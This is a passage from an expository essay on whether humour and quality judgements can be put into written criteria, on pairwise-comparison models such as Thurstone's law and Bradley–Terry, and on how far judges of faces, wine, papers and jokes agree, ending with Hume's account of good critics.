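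The result surprised the authors, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate. It also gives incongruity theory some support, because one of the two strongest criteria for jokes was whether the joke sets up one reading, hides another and then flips to it with a justified reveal. On its own, this criterion has an AUC of 0.607, so it predicts upvotes only weakly.

However, the 85% is a share of what the full model could recover, and the full model itself misorders about 24 pairs in 100. The pairs were also fairly easy. Each came from a group of jokes of similar length, format and topic, and paired a joke from the group's top quarter by upvotes with one from its bottom quarter. The test therefore does not cover the choice between a good joke and an excellent one.

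### Missed criteria and spurious cues

A gap could appear only because nobody thought of the right criteria. Spangher and colleagues used four automated methods to find criteria, such as showing a language model texts with their verdicts and asking what might explain the differences. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from existing rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so an unusually perceptive editor might still find better criteria.

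To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology. If 40% of the butterfly species caught on the last day are new to the collector, plenty of species must remain. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and G the improvement in AUC that the search has produced so far. The criteria still undiscovered should then be worth at most

G · μ / (1 − μ)

provided that a search tends to find the valuable criteria first. For joke upvotes the search raised the AUC from 0.689 to 0.721, so G is 0.032, and μ was about 0.4. The bound comes to roughly 0.02, which is more than half of the joke gap of 0.039. If criteria worth that much do exist, the written share for jokes would be about 93%.

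The gap is much harder to explain by missing criteria for upvotes on short stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people write stories in response to prompts. The AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144 and was levelling off at about 0.668, while the full model reached 0.792. A single missing criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the best round of the search did to close that gap. For jokes, one that added about as much as the best round might be enough.

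The opposite danger is that the full model does well by picking up *spurious cues*, features that predict the verdict but have nothing to do with quality. A joke might get more upvotes because of the time of day it was posted. To test each suspect feature, the researchers scrambled the words of a text, which destroys a punchline but preserves the text's length and vocabulary, and checked whether the feature still predicted the verdict. They also checked whether it predicted anything among texts of the same period, topic or length, and asked a language model whether it measured the quality of the work or the circumstances around it. To test the procedure itself, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones, and the procedure caught it.

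They deleted some spurious features from the texts and compared texts that were matched on others. As a further check, they subtracted from the full model's score everything that the known spurious features could linearly predict. The story model fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the written criteria. The text-only joke model fell from 0.747 to 0.641, below the written criteria. They regard the joke model's drop as uninformative about the gap, because the subtraction also removes real quality that correlates with a spurious feature. For example, a longer story may also be a better one. That is a fair point, but the joke gap, unlike the story gap, has not passed this check.

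Someone also has to decide what counts as spurious. The list for jokes includes overlap with stock material, but having heard a joke before is a good reason not to laugh at it. The paper acknowledges that this decision depends on what one is trying to measure, and that no statistical test can make it.

### Where the gaps are large

Creative writing and peer review have the largest gaps, at 34–39% of the recoverable signal. Results vary within each field too, as these tasks from Spangher and colleagues illustrate:

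| Task | Programs (AUC) | With written criteria (AUC) | Full model (AUC) | Share carried by written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes: removed by moderators or kept | 0.603 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 96% |
| Jokes: staff picks in a television hashtag game | 0.569 | 0.703 | 0.732 | 88% |
| Jokes: upvotes on r/Jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Papers: accepted or rejected by a conference | – | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
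| Papers: number of citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Stories: upvotes on r/WritingPrompts | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

Written criteria reproduce moderators' decisions almost completely, which makes sense because moderators enforce the forum's posted rules. Across all fields, the criteria were easiest to put into words when experts picked a few winners from a pool, and hardest when crowds voted.

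Gaps also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a verdict, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks. The authors take this as support for Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but the support is weak because the number of people depends mostly on the type of verdict. One person accepts an answer, about four reviewers assess a paper, and a crowd upvotes a story. For crowd votes, the number of people is often what the model has to predict. Upvotes on r/Jokes also come from a crowd, but their gap is small.

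Another experiment suggests that some of the gap comes from knowledge of other texts. The authors gave the written-criteria predictor a crude memory of how people had judged the most similar texts in the training data. This closed 46% of the gap for citations, 12% for story upvotes and none of it for jokes. How often a paper gets cited depends on what else its field has published, and no criterion applied to the paper alone can capture that. A well-read judge therefore has an advantage in predicting citations, even if everything the judge knows could be put into words.

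Two people also read 50 texts per task that the full model scored high and the written criteria scored low. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities but found them hard to describe further, and attempts to turn such observations into new criteria barely narrowed the gap.

### Picking a winner

Another test measured how often each predictor picked a text that people had favoured. Each predictor chose one text from a group, such as stories written to the same prompt, in which people had favoured some texts and not others. Across 523 story prompts, the full model picked a favoured story 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the written criteria and 54% for a random choice. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks.

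The evidence on humour is much thinner. Only ten groups of r/Jokes posts were usable, and the full model got all ten right while the written criteria got nine. But on New Yorker captions, judged by the crowd's ratings, the written criteria picked a favoured caption in 48 of 64 contests and the full model in only 32. Neither predictor was given the cartoons, so the main averages exclude this task.

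They then had language models write new stories, jokes and mathematical answers, and mixed these with human ones. On average, the text that the full model scored highest was at the 71st percentile under the written criteria, and the text that the criteria scored highest was at the 69th percentile under the full model. This difference would make sense if the full model can detect most of what the criteria describe, while the criteria miss some of what the full model has learned. But the difference is only about two points (the paper's main text rounds the figures to 0.7 and 0.6), and it is reversed for the mathematical answers. It might also result from the coarse scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. They did not train a writer model against either score, which would put far more pressure on the criteria than picking one text out of about twenty.

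The predictors' top-ranked stories for a prompt about a necromancer show how they disagree. Under the written criteria, the top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue, with top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top story was a first-person account with a strong voice and no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22. No human verdicts were available for the new stories, so it is unknown which story readers would have preferred.

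### A rubric needs a reader

The authors tried to rule out other explanations for the gap, such as weak judges and badly worded criteria. The remaining gap reflects what one trained model learned from the verdicts that the criteria did not capture, and the authors do not claim that this is tacit knowledge. The gap might widen with a stronger full model or narrow with a better rubric. Upvotes are only a rough sign of what people find funny. Even if part of the gap is tacit knowledge, the experiments do not separate the bodily kind from the collective kind.

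The written share also depends on which model applies the criteria. In a separate run over 16,000 jokes, programs and written criteria together reached an AUC of 0.752 when the study's main model judge applied the criteria. When three other models applied the same criteria, the AUC was only 0.68 to 0.70. Part of that drop may arise because the authors developed the criteria using the main judge. But the drop is larger than the entire joke gap, so whether jokes count as easy or hard to articulate can depend on the choice of judge.

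This is less strange than it sounds, because many of the criteria rely mostly on the judge's own knowledge and taste. The strongest one for jokes is how shareable a joke is, and a judge can assess that only by drawing on a great deal of knowledge about what people share. One criterion for mathematical proofs is "elegance and beauty". Sibley claimed that no list of *non-aesthetic* features is enough, and a rubric that includes beauty does not test that claim. The programs come closer to testing it, since they count words and paragraphs, which takes no taste, and on r/Jokes they recover about half of the signal. Sibley could accept that result as shrewd guessing. Much of the other half depends on a judge who already knows what a good reveal is, so a developer who gives the same rubric to a different judge changes the objective function.

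## Turning comparisons into a scale

A developer who cannot write down the criterion can collect people's judgements and infer a score from them. The developer can ask judges for the score directly, as The New Yorker does with its three ratings, but people use rating scales differently. Simpson, Do Dinh and colleagues (2019) note in *Predicting Humorousness and Metaphor Novelty with Gaussian Process Preference Learning* that when people score texts from zero to ten, some keep to the middle and others prefer the extremes. The same person's scores also drift, so a six at the start of a session may not mean the same as a six later on. Coarse scales also produce ties, which don't help identify the best option.

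In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge only says which of two options is better, so they don't have to interpret a rating scale or use it consistently from one joke to the next. But n jokes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is more than eight million for 4,030 jokes, so a practical method has to work from a small fraction of them.

A comparison also leaves out how much funnier one item is than the other. In *Predicting the Humorousness of Tweets Using Gaussian Process Preference Learning*, Miller, Do Dinh and colleagues (2020) worked with Spanish tweets that people had already rated from 1 to 5. Their method needed comparisons, so they turned the ratings into pairs, which made a narrow win look the same as a wide one. When they converted the output back into ratings, its typical error was 1.81 points, against 0.74 for the best system in the same competition and 2.46 for a baseline that gave every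 tweet a 3. They suspect that the conversion was partly responsible, along with language resources more formal than Twitter. Comparisons may still be a good way to collect people's judgements, but this result gives little reason to turn existing ratings into comparisons.

### Thurstone's law

If the same person compares the same two jokes on several days, the verdict may change. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this inconsistency as a unit of measurement. Suppose that each time a judge looks at a handwriting sample, it makes an impression of a certain excellence, and that these impressions vary around a typical value. The judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If the typical values are far apart, the variation rarely changes the verdict, and if they are close, the verdict is nearly a coin toss. The share of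 wins therefore indicates the distance:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of the two impressions, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. x₁₂ is the share of wins converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 84% becomes 1.

The full equation has more unknowns than data, because each pair could have its own r. Thurstone therefore describes five cases that add assumptions step by step. Case II, for example, replaces one judge who compares a pair many times with many judges who each compare it once. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and assumes all the σ are equal. With that common σ as the unit, the distance is √2 · x₁₂, so a joke that beats another 70% of the time is 0.74 units ahead of it.

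Equal variation is a substantial assumption. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone considers three samples, where B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B equally often. Impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as those of B. The gap between B and C is then one and a half times as wide as the gap between A and B, because when impressions vary more, it takes a wider gap to produce the same 71%. Jokes probably differ in this way too, since an absurd joke may strike the same reader as brilliant one day and pointless the next. The error is hard to detect from votes. Case V predicts that C beats A 87% of the time, while the correct figure is 85%, and telling the two apart with any confidence would take over a thousand votes on that pair.

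### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative of Case V in 1952. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option i a *strength* s_i, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

When i and j have equal strengths, the chance that i beats j is one half, and it rises towards 1 as i's lead grows. The curve has almost the same shape as Thurstone's, but the arithmetic is easier because the odds that i beats j are exp(s_i − s_j) to 1.

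Suppose caption A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 60%. The odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2, so

s_A − s_B = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85
s_B − s_C = ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41

Adding the two differences gives s_A − s_C ≈ 1.25, which the formula converts to a 78% chance that A beats C, although nobody has compared them. Thurstone's Case V also predicts 78%. The same method can rank thousands of jokes from a fraction of the possible pairs, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the jokes. With real votes, a program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

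The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no zero at which jokes stop being funny, and a batch of dreadful captions can get the same strengths as a batch of brilliant ones. The size of a difference reflects how reliably one caption beats another, not how much funnier it is. If a judge always finds A slightly funnier than B, A wins every vote and the best-fitting difference is infinite.

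Strengths don't show whether one person feels a preference more intensely than another. If two readers each prefer A to B 70% of the time, the model gives both the same gap of 0.85 between A and B, even if one laughs much harder than the other. When the votes come from a crowd, the 30% who chose B may consistently prefer it, but the model treats the split as wavering.

### Other options on the page

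For choices among more than two options, the usual extension comes from a 1959 book by Duncan Luce. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation summarises *Luce's choice axiom* as saying that the presence or absence of other options should not affect the probability that people choose one option over another. One consequence, which Decision Science News calls the ratio rule, is that an option's chance of being chosen is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The strengths in this rule are the exponentials of the ones above, so A, B and C can have 3.5, 1.5 and 1. With all three captions on the page, A should get 58% of the votes (3.5/6), B 25% and C 17%. A still leads B by 7 to 3. With only two options, the ratio rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

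The axiom fails when options resemble each other. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 40%, and someone adds A′, the same joke as A in slightly different words. The ratio rule predicts that B's share will fall to 25%. But readers who preferred B to A have little reason to change their minds, so B should keep about 40%, while A and A′ split the rest, about 30% each. B then wins a vote that it would have lost to either version alone. The New Yorker's final vote among three captions could go wrong this way if two finalists made the same joke.

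Unrelated options can also affect a choice. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) discuss a model in which the brain scales the value of each option by the values of the others on offer, and cite a 2013 experiment that confirmed several of the model's predictions. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that people's choices among lotteries changed in systematically inconsistent ways when the set of lotteries grew or shrank.

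Even with two options, the order in which a judge sees them can matter. Thurstone notes that an unusually fine sample can make the one next to it look worse, whereas a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both. He expected this contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting, and stronger for weights and shades of grey. Jokes are complicated, but one joke can also spoil the next by using up its surprise. Experimenters often randomise the order, or add a constant to the formula for whichever option comes first. Randomising stops the order from favouring any particular joke across the whole set of votes, but the order still affects individual verdicts.

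### When one scale does not fit

Suppose someone collects votes on A against C, and A wins only 55% of them instead of the predicted 78%. With 20 votes on each of the three pairs, this could easily be chance. With 100 on each, a discrepancy this large would occur roughly once in 300 times if the model were right. A program will still return strengths. If each pair has the same number of votes, those strengths imply that A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 63%. None of these figures matches the votes, but a user who looks only at the strengths will not notice.

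This failure does not mean that anyone's preferences are inconsistent. *Stochastic transitivity* requires choices to show a consistent order even though they vary, and it has several forms, some stricter than others. Given the 70% and the 60%, each condition below sets a different minimum for how often A must be chosen over C.

| Condition | Required share for A over C | Does 55% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
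| Bradley–Terry model | about 78% | No |
| Strong stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two shares | 70% or more | No |
| Weak stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least half the time | 50% or more | Yes |
| Triangle inequality: P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1 | 30% or more | Yes |

The triangle inequality describes a judge who always has a proper ranking, but not always the same one. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who always meets a student at the nearest available place. From nearest to farthest, the order is ABC from Monday's classroom, BCA from Wednesday's and CAB from Friday's. Over many weeks, the academic chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The totals form a cycle even though each choice follows a proper ranking. A reader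 whose taste in jokes changes with mood could produce the same pattern.

A developer who gets 55% can therefore keep the ranking A, B, C, but should not rely on the distances between them. The developer could also fit more than one scale. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) includes models for people with several conflicting utilities, like the editor who would not settle on a single weight for surprise.

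### One person's choices in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that following one consistent rule can produce circular preferences. The rule is to choose by the more important quality, or by a second quality when the options differ only slightly on the first. For example, an editor might choose the funnier of two captions, but the shorter one when they are about equally funny. If each caption in a series is slightly funnier and longer than the one before, the editor prefers each caption to the next, but prefers the last to the first because the small differences in funniness have added up.

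Tversky tested this with five gambles, which ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences easy to ignore. Tversky pretested 18 students, picked eight whose choices suggested the pattern, and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. One student chose each gamble over the one with the next lower prize 75–85% of the time, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. After the experiment, the participants said they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

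Regenwetter and colleagues dispute this reading. They report that a 1985 reanalysis found an error in the test and that only one of the violations was significant after correction. They also object that violating weak stochastic transitivity proves little, as the academic's meetings show. Of 107 sets of choices pooled across people in other studies, only four significantly violated the triangle inequalities.

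The choices of the student described above are harder to explain by changing rankings. That student chose the first gamble over the fourth 45% of the time, the fourth over the fifth 85%, and the first over the fifth 15%. Since 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, these shares also break the triangle inequality, although each rests on only 20 choices. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports a Bayesian analysis that found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for three of Tversky's eight participants and about a quarter of participants in four later replications. Butler and Pogrebna designed lotteries for which a circle can even be the most common pattern. So some people do seem to choose in circles, at least among gambles that researchers built to produce them. How often this happens with jokes is a separate question, since a joke's qualities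 are not displayed for people to compare.

### Four thousand short texts

Simpson and colleagues had American crowd workers compare 4,030 texts, which averaged 11 words. Most were puns, and 632 were proverbs or aphorisms. The researchers paired each text at random with 14 others, making 28,210 pairs, and five workers judged each pair.

The simplest way to score the texts is *best–worst scaling*. In its original form, judges choose the best and worst items from a small set, and an item's score is the share of times they called it best minus the share of times they called it worst. With pairs, the score is the share of votes won minus the share lost, so a text that wins 50 of its 70 votes and loses 20 gets 0.43. This is quick to compute, but a win over a dull proverb counts as much as a win over the best pun in the collection. The method also can't score a text that nobody has compared.

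*Gaussian process preference learning* addresses both problems. It extends Thurstone's model by assuming that similar texts have similar strengths. A Gaussian process treats all the strengths as jointly normal, and the correlation between any two depends on how similar the texts are. A win for one text then raises the estimates for similar texts, including ones that no judge has seen, and estimates are less certain for texts unlike any in the data.

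The researchers described each text using the average of its words' embeddings and the average frequency of its words and word pairs. Each embedding is a list of 300 numbers, and words with similar uses have similar embeddings. Averaging the embeddings ignores word order, so the model had very little information about where the punchline came.

They trained the model on comparisons among 60% of the texts and had it rank texts it had never seen. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That is respectable for such crude features, but far from a dependable ranking. On texts that appeared in the training comparisons, the model did better than best–worst counting when votes were scarce. With more votes, counting did as well as the model, and it did better when the votes were concentrated on fewer pairs. However, this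 test favours counting because the reference scores are themselves best–worst counts from the full set of votes.

Siekiera, Köppel and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Creative Language Characteristics in Small Data Scenarios*, raised the correlation on the same texts to 0.61 by combining the method with a neural network and richer descriptions of the sentences. BERT, an early language model, reached 0.62 by itself. When trained on only a tenth of the texts, BERT fell to 0.12, while the best combined model reached 0.46. The assumption that similar texts are similarly funny seems to help most when there are few verdicts to learn from.

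### What a good fit proves

Using all the votes and no information about the wording, Simpson and colleagues' model produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the best–worst counts. This does not show that a single scale fits the votes, because both methods produce a single ranking whatever the votes are. A proper test checks whether the strengths reproduce the share of wins in each pair, including pairs left out of the fitting. If they do, one number per joke is enough to summarise these judges' verdicts. That result is informative because the test can fail, as it did when A got only 55% against C.

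The Bradley–Terry model can fit judges' votes well even if the strengths it assigns don't measure a property of the joke. Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct". If tired judges tend to pick the shorter text, and do so more reliably as the difference in length grows, the model could fit their votes perfectly, but the strengths would measure brevity. Using different judges, or asking "which is cleverer?", could also produce an excellent fit with different strengths.

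Showing that the strengths measure funniness requires evidence from outside the comparisons. Simpson and colleagues offer a modest example. Earlier researchers had labelled which of the texts were puns, and both the model and the best–worst counts ranked a randomly chosen pun above a randomly chosen other text about 80% of the time. The votes were therefore related to joking, but a scale could pass this test and still rank the puns themselves by how familiar they were.

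## How far judges agree and whose judgement counts

When 70 out of 100 people prefer one joke to another, the Bradley–Terry model treats the split as people wavering between the two. But the other 30 may have stable tastes of their own, or nearly all of them may belong to one group, such as teenagers. If people are wavering, collecting more votes will average that out. If they have stable tastes, a developer could show different people different jokes, and if groups differ, the developer has to decide which group the jokes are for. To tell wavering from stable taste, the developer needs the same people to judge the same jokes twice.

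### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, used this design to study how far people agree about which faces are attractive. In the first of three experiments, 31 people rated 77 photographs from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later. A judge's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74 on average, while the ratings of two different judges correlated at about 0.40. Inconsistency in each judge's own ratings therefore cannot fully explain why judges disagreed with one another.

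The repeated ratings make it possible to split the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some faces get higher ratings from judges in general (shared taste) | 34.0% |
| Particular judges repeatedly favour particular faces (private taste) | 32.7% |
| Some judges give higher ratings to all faces | 12.6% |
| A judge's general level shifts between sessions | 2.4% |
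| Remaining inconsistency | 18.2% |

Suppose the average judge gives Mary's face a 5. If Anne, who otherwise rates faces like everyone else, gives it a 7 in both sessions, the difference counts as private taste. If she gives it a 7 one week and a 3 the next, it counts as inconsistency. Private taste makes up 32.7 / (32.7 + 34.0), or 49%, of the stable variation. This rises to 57% if generous judges really like the faces more, rather than just using the scale differently. Hönekopp found some evidence that they do in a later experiment, where judges who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces for longer.

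In another of the experiments, Asian, Black and white judges rated faces from all three groups. Judges rated faces from their own group only slightly higher, at an average of 3.5 against 3.3 for the others. Private taste made up 56% of the stable variation, so most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between these groups.

These percentages depend heavily on which faces people compare. Hönekopp separated the faces with middling average ratings from those with very high or very low ones. Private taste made up 84% of the stable variation among the middling faces and only 35% among the extreme ones. The variance due to private taste was similar in both groups (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance due to shared taste was only 0.13 among the middling faces, compared with 1.26 among the extreme ones. Once optimisation has discarded the options most people dislike, those left have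 similar average appeal, so the choice among them may depend mostly on who is judging.

How far judges agree also depends on what they are judging. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method and found that private taste plays a much larger part in judgements of abstract art than in judgements of faces.

Hönekopp's main complaint was that researchers had mistaken reliable averages for shared taste. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of r, the averages from one panel of k judges should correlate with those from another such panel at

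R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With 80 judges and r = 0.10, R is 0.90. Two such panels would produce nearly the same ranking, although any two people on them barely agree. A reliable ranking therefore shows what judges like on average, but may be a poor guide to what any one person likes.

### The same wine and the same papers

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports how consistently individual judges scored the same wine. From 2005 to 2008, panels of four expert judges tasted flights of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. Only about 10% of them kept their scores for the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Because the judge and the wine were the same each time, differences in personal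 taste cannot explain this inconsistency, though the wine tasted just before may have affected the scores.

A follow-up used *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of ratings. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A weighted version counts a disagreement between bronze and gold as worse than one between silver and gold. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, suggested 0.7 as the minimum for an expert. In each of two studies, fewer than 30% of the judges reached it.

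Scientists have tested their own judgement in a similar way. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%), according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* by Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who had chaired the process. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023). Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%.

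The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and most of their agreement was about rejections. If one committee accepted a paper in 2021, there was a 50.6% chance that the other had rejected it. They agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or other special mention. One committee picked 29 and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence also analysed the variance in the 2014 review scores. After they removed differences in reviewers' generosity, half of the remaining variance reflected opinions shared across reviewers and half was particular to individual reviewers. They call the second half subjective, but no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so it could reflect stable opinion, inconsistency or both.

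They also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They compared review scores with citations seven years later and found almost no correlation among accepted papers (0.05), but some among rejected papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and correlations tend to shrink when only high-scoring papers are included. Still, the wine judges were also more consistent about the wines they disliked than the ones they liked. If humour works the same way, a panel may be more useful for removing bad jokes than for choosing the best one.

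### Agreement about jokes

Ritchie, Munro and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating humorous properties of texts*, asked separately whether a text is a joke and how funny it is, two questions that annotators often face together. Eighty students read short stories with different endings, only one of which was a proper punchline. When a story had its punchline, students judged it a joke 96% of the time. They agreed much less about funniness. With the middle ratings left out, only one of the 16 jokes had a statistically significant majority, with 13 students rating it highly funny and one not. Five of the others leaned towards funny, eight leaned the other way and two were tied. With only about 20 students per joke, the study could easily have missed a moderate shared preference.

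The same data show how misleading kappa can be. For the stories with punchlines it was only 0.015, despite the near-unanimous verdicts. If two judges each say "joke" 96% of the time, they will agree about 92% of the time by chance, which leaves little further agreement for kappa to measure. When the researchers added stories with irrelevant endings, which most students called non-jokes, kappa rose to 0.83, although the verdicts on the original stories stayed the same. *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) cites a kappa of about 0.49 for a set of pun annotations as typical of humour. That suggests moderate agreement, but it is hard to compare with other figures without knowing the mix of texts. A low kappa can also reflect real disagreement, as it did when children aged 8 to 11 judged whether punning riddles were jokes and had a kappa of 0.053.

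Professionals disagree as well. Toplyn and Amir, in *JEST*, had seven television joke writers, with over 120 years of combined experience, rate 80 short texts from 0 to 3. Agreement between individuals was only 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that accounts for the order of the ratings. But the reliability of the seven writers' average was 0.82, which is also what the formula for R gives for k = 7 and r = 0.40. The writers were supposed to rate how funny typical American adults would find each text, not how funny they found it themselves. Some must therefore have been wrong about the audience, but nobody tested the texts on an audience to see which.

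Toplyn and Amir then based their official ratings on the three writers who spread their ratings most evenly over the scale, partly because they think a chatbot should be fairly generous about its users' jokes. Agreement rose to 0.68, and the share of texts that the majority rated "very funny" rose from 18% to 35%. The average ratings of the three and of all seven put the texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95. Either panel could therefore be used to find the funniest text, but a developer's choice of panel would affect whether a chatbot laughs at a given joke.

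### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement limits how well anyone can predict a verdict. Suppose the votes on three pairs of captions split 60/40, 75/25 and 90/10. Someone who knows the splits but not who is voting can do no better than predict the majority's choice every time. That prediction is right for 60%, 75% and 90% of the votes, or 75% on average. The limit is higher if the task is to predict the verdict of a panel:

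| Split among all voters | One random vote | Majority of three random votes | Majority of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60% | 65% | 100% |
| 75/25 | 75% | 84% | 100% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 82% | 100% |

An accuracy of 75% can therefore be the best possible score or a mediocre one, depending on whether the target was a single vote or the whole crowd's verdict. A predictor that has learned individual voters' tastes could exceed 75% on single votes if the minority in each pair consists of people with stable tastes, but not if the minority votes come from wavering.

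Human accuracy on such a test is not an upper limit either. In the example, a typical voter who reports their own preference matches the majority 75% of the time and another random voter only about 66%. A predictor trained on many votes could beat that voter at both. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case with New Yorker captions. Three people tried to tell high-quality captions from others written for the same cartoon. They matched the crowd's choices 83.7% of the time but the magazine editors' choices only 64.6%, and a trained model did better than they did on the editors' choices. The same people took both tests, so much of their apparent skill depended on whose verdict counted as correct.

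### Pairs and groups of ten

Zhang and colleagues tested how well crowd workers and a former New Yorker cartoon editor could identify the higher-ranked captions from a contest. Crowd workers saw one caption from the top ten and one ranked between 1,000th and 1,009th, and picked the higher-ranked one in about 61% of pairs. The editor took a different test, choosing the funnier group after seeing all ten top captions next to all ten lower-ranked ones, and scored 94%.

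Ten captions provide more evidence than one. A single caption from the top ten may fail to amuse a judge, but the whole set is less likely to. Suppose a judge's impression of each caption varies independently, as in Thurstone's model, and the judge adds up the impressions in each group. The expected difference between the groups is then ten times as large as for a pair, but the random variation is only √10, or about 3.2, times as large. A judge who gets 61% of pairs right would get 81% of groups right, and one who gets 94% of groups right might get only 69% of pairs right.

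The workers, however, did not do better with the larger groups. They scored only 57.5% on the group test, perhaps because reading twenty captions carefully is tiring, while the expert score was 94%. Experts also seem to do well on pairs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, put expert accuracy on such pairs at about 90%, although they also describe a model with 82.4% as matching the experts.

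The workers were asked to pick the funniest caption, not to guess how visitors to the magazine's website had voted, so their score doesn't show that they are bad at recognising funny captions. If the visitors would split 61 to 39 on a typical pair, workers with the same tastes would score 61% by answering honestly. The editor's score shows excellent knowledge of what this audience likes, but whether it also shows better taste depends on what would make one person's taste better than another's.

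### Hume's good critics

David Hume's answer, in the 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, was that beauty is not a quality in things themselves, but that some people are better judges of it than others. Hume's good critic has five marks:

- strong sense, which includes understanding what a work is for and how its parts serve that purpose
- delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient, however faint
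- practice with the kind of work in question
- experience of comparing works of different quality
- freedom from prejudice, such as friendship or rivalry with the author

The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such critics. Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from the same barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

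The usual objection is that this is circular. Good art is what good critics approve of, but we seem able to recognise good critics only by their approval of good art. The philosopher Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that some of the marks of a good critic also show up outside art. We can find out whether someone reasons well, perceives fine differences or is prejudiced without asking which poems they like. Practice and comparison are harder to separate from art, since it matters whether a critic has practised on good examples.

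Hodgson's test also avoids the circularity. A judge who gives three samples from one bottle three different medals lacks the consistency a good critic needs, and we can see this without knowing which wine is best. But such tests can only rule judges out. Cortes and Lawrence's imaginary committee, which judges by counting references, would pass any test of consistency.

Hume also relied on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century London, so fashion and local prejudice cannot explain his appeal. Works that have lasted can help to identify good critics, whose verdicts can then guide us on new works. The test helps less with captions, because an excellent topical joke may be incomprehensible a decade later.

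Another objection is that even if good critics exist, it is unclear why anyone else should care what they like. A reader who enjoys a caption loses nothing by learning that an expert finds it wordy. Hume's defenders can reply that critics find things other people would also enjoy with some practice. That is a good reason to consult critics about novels or wine, but a weaker one for a caption, which readers will glance at only once.

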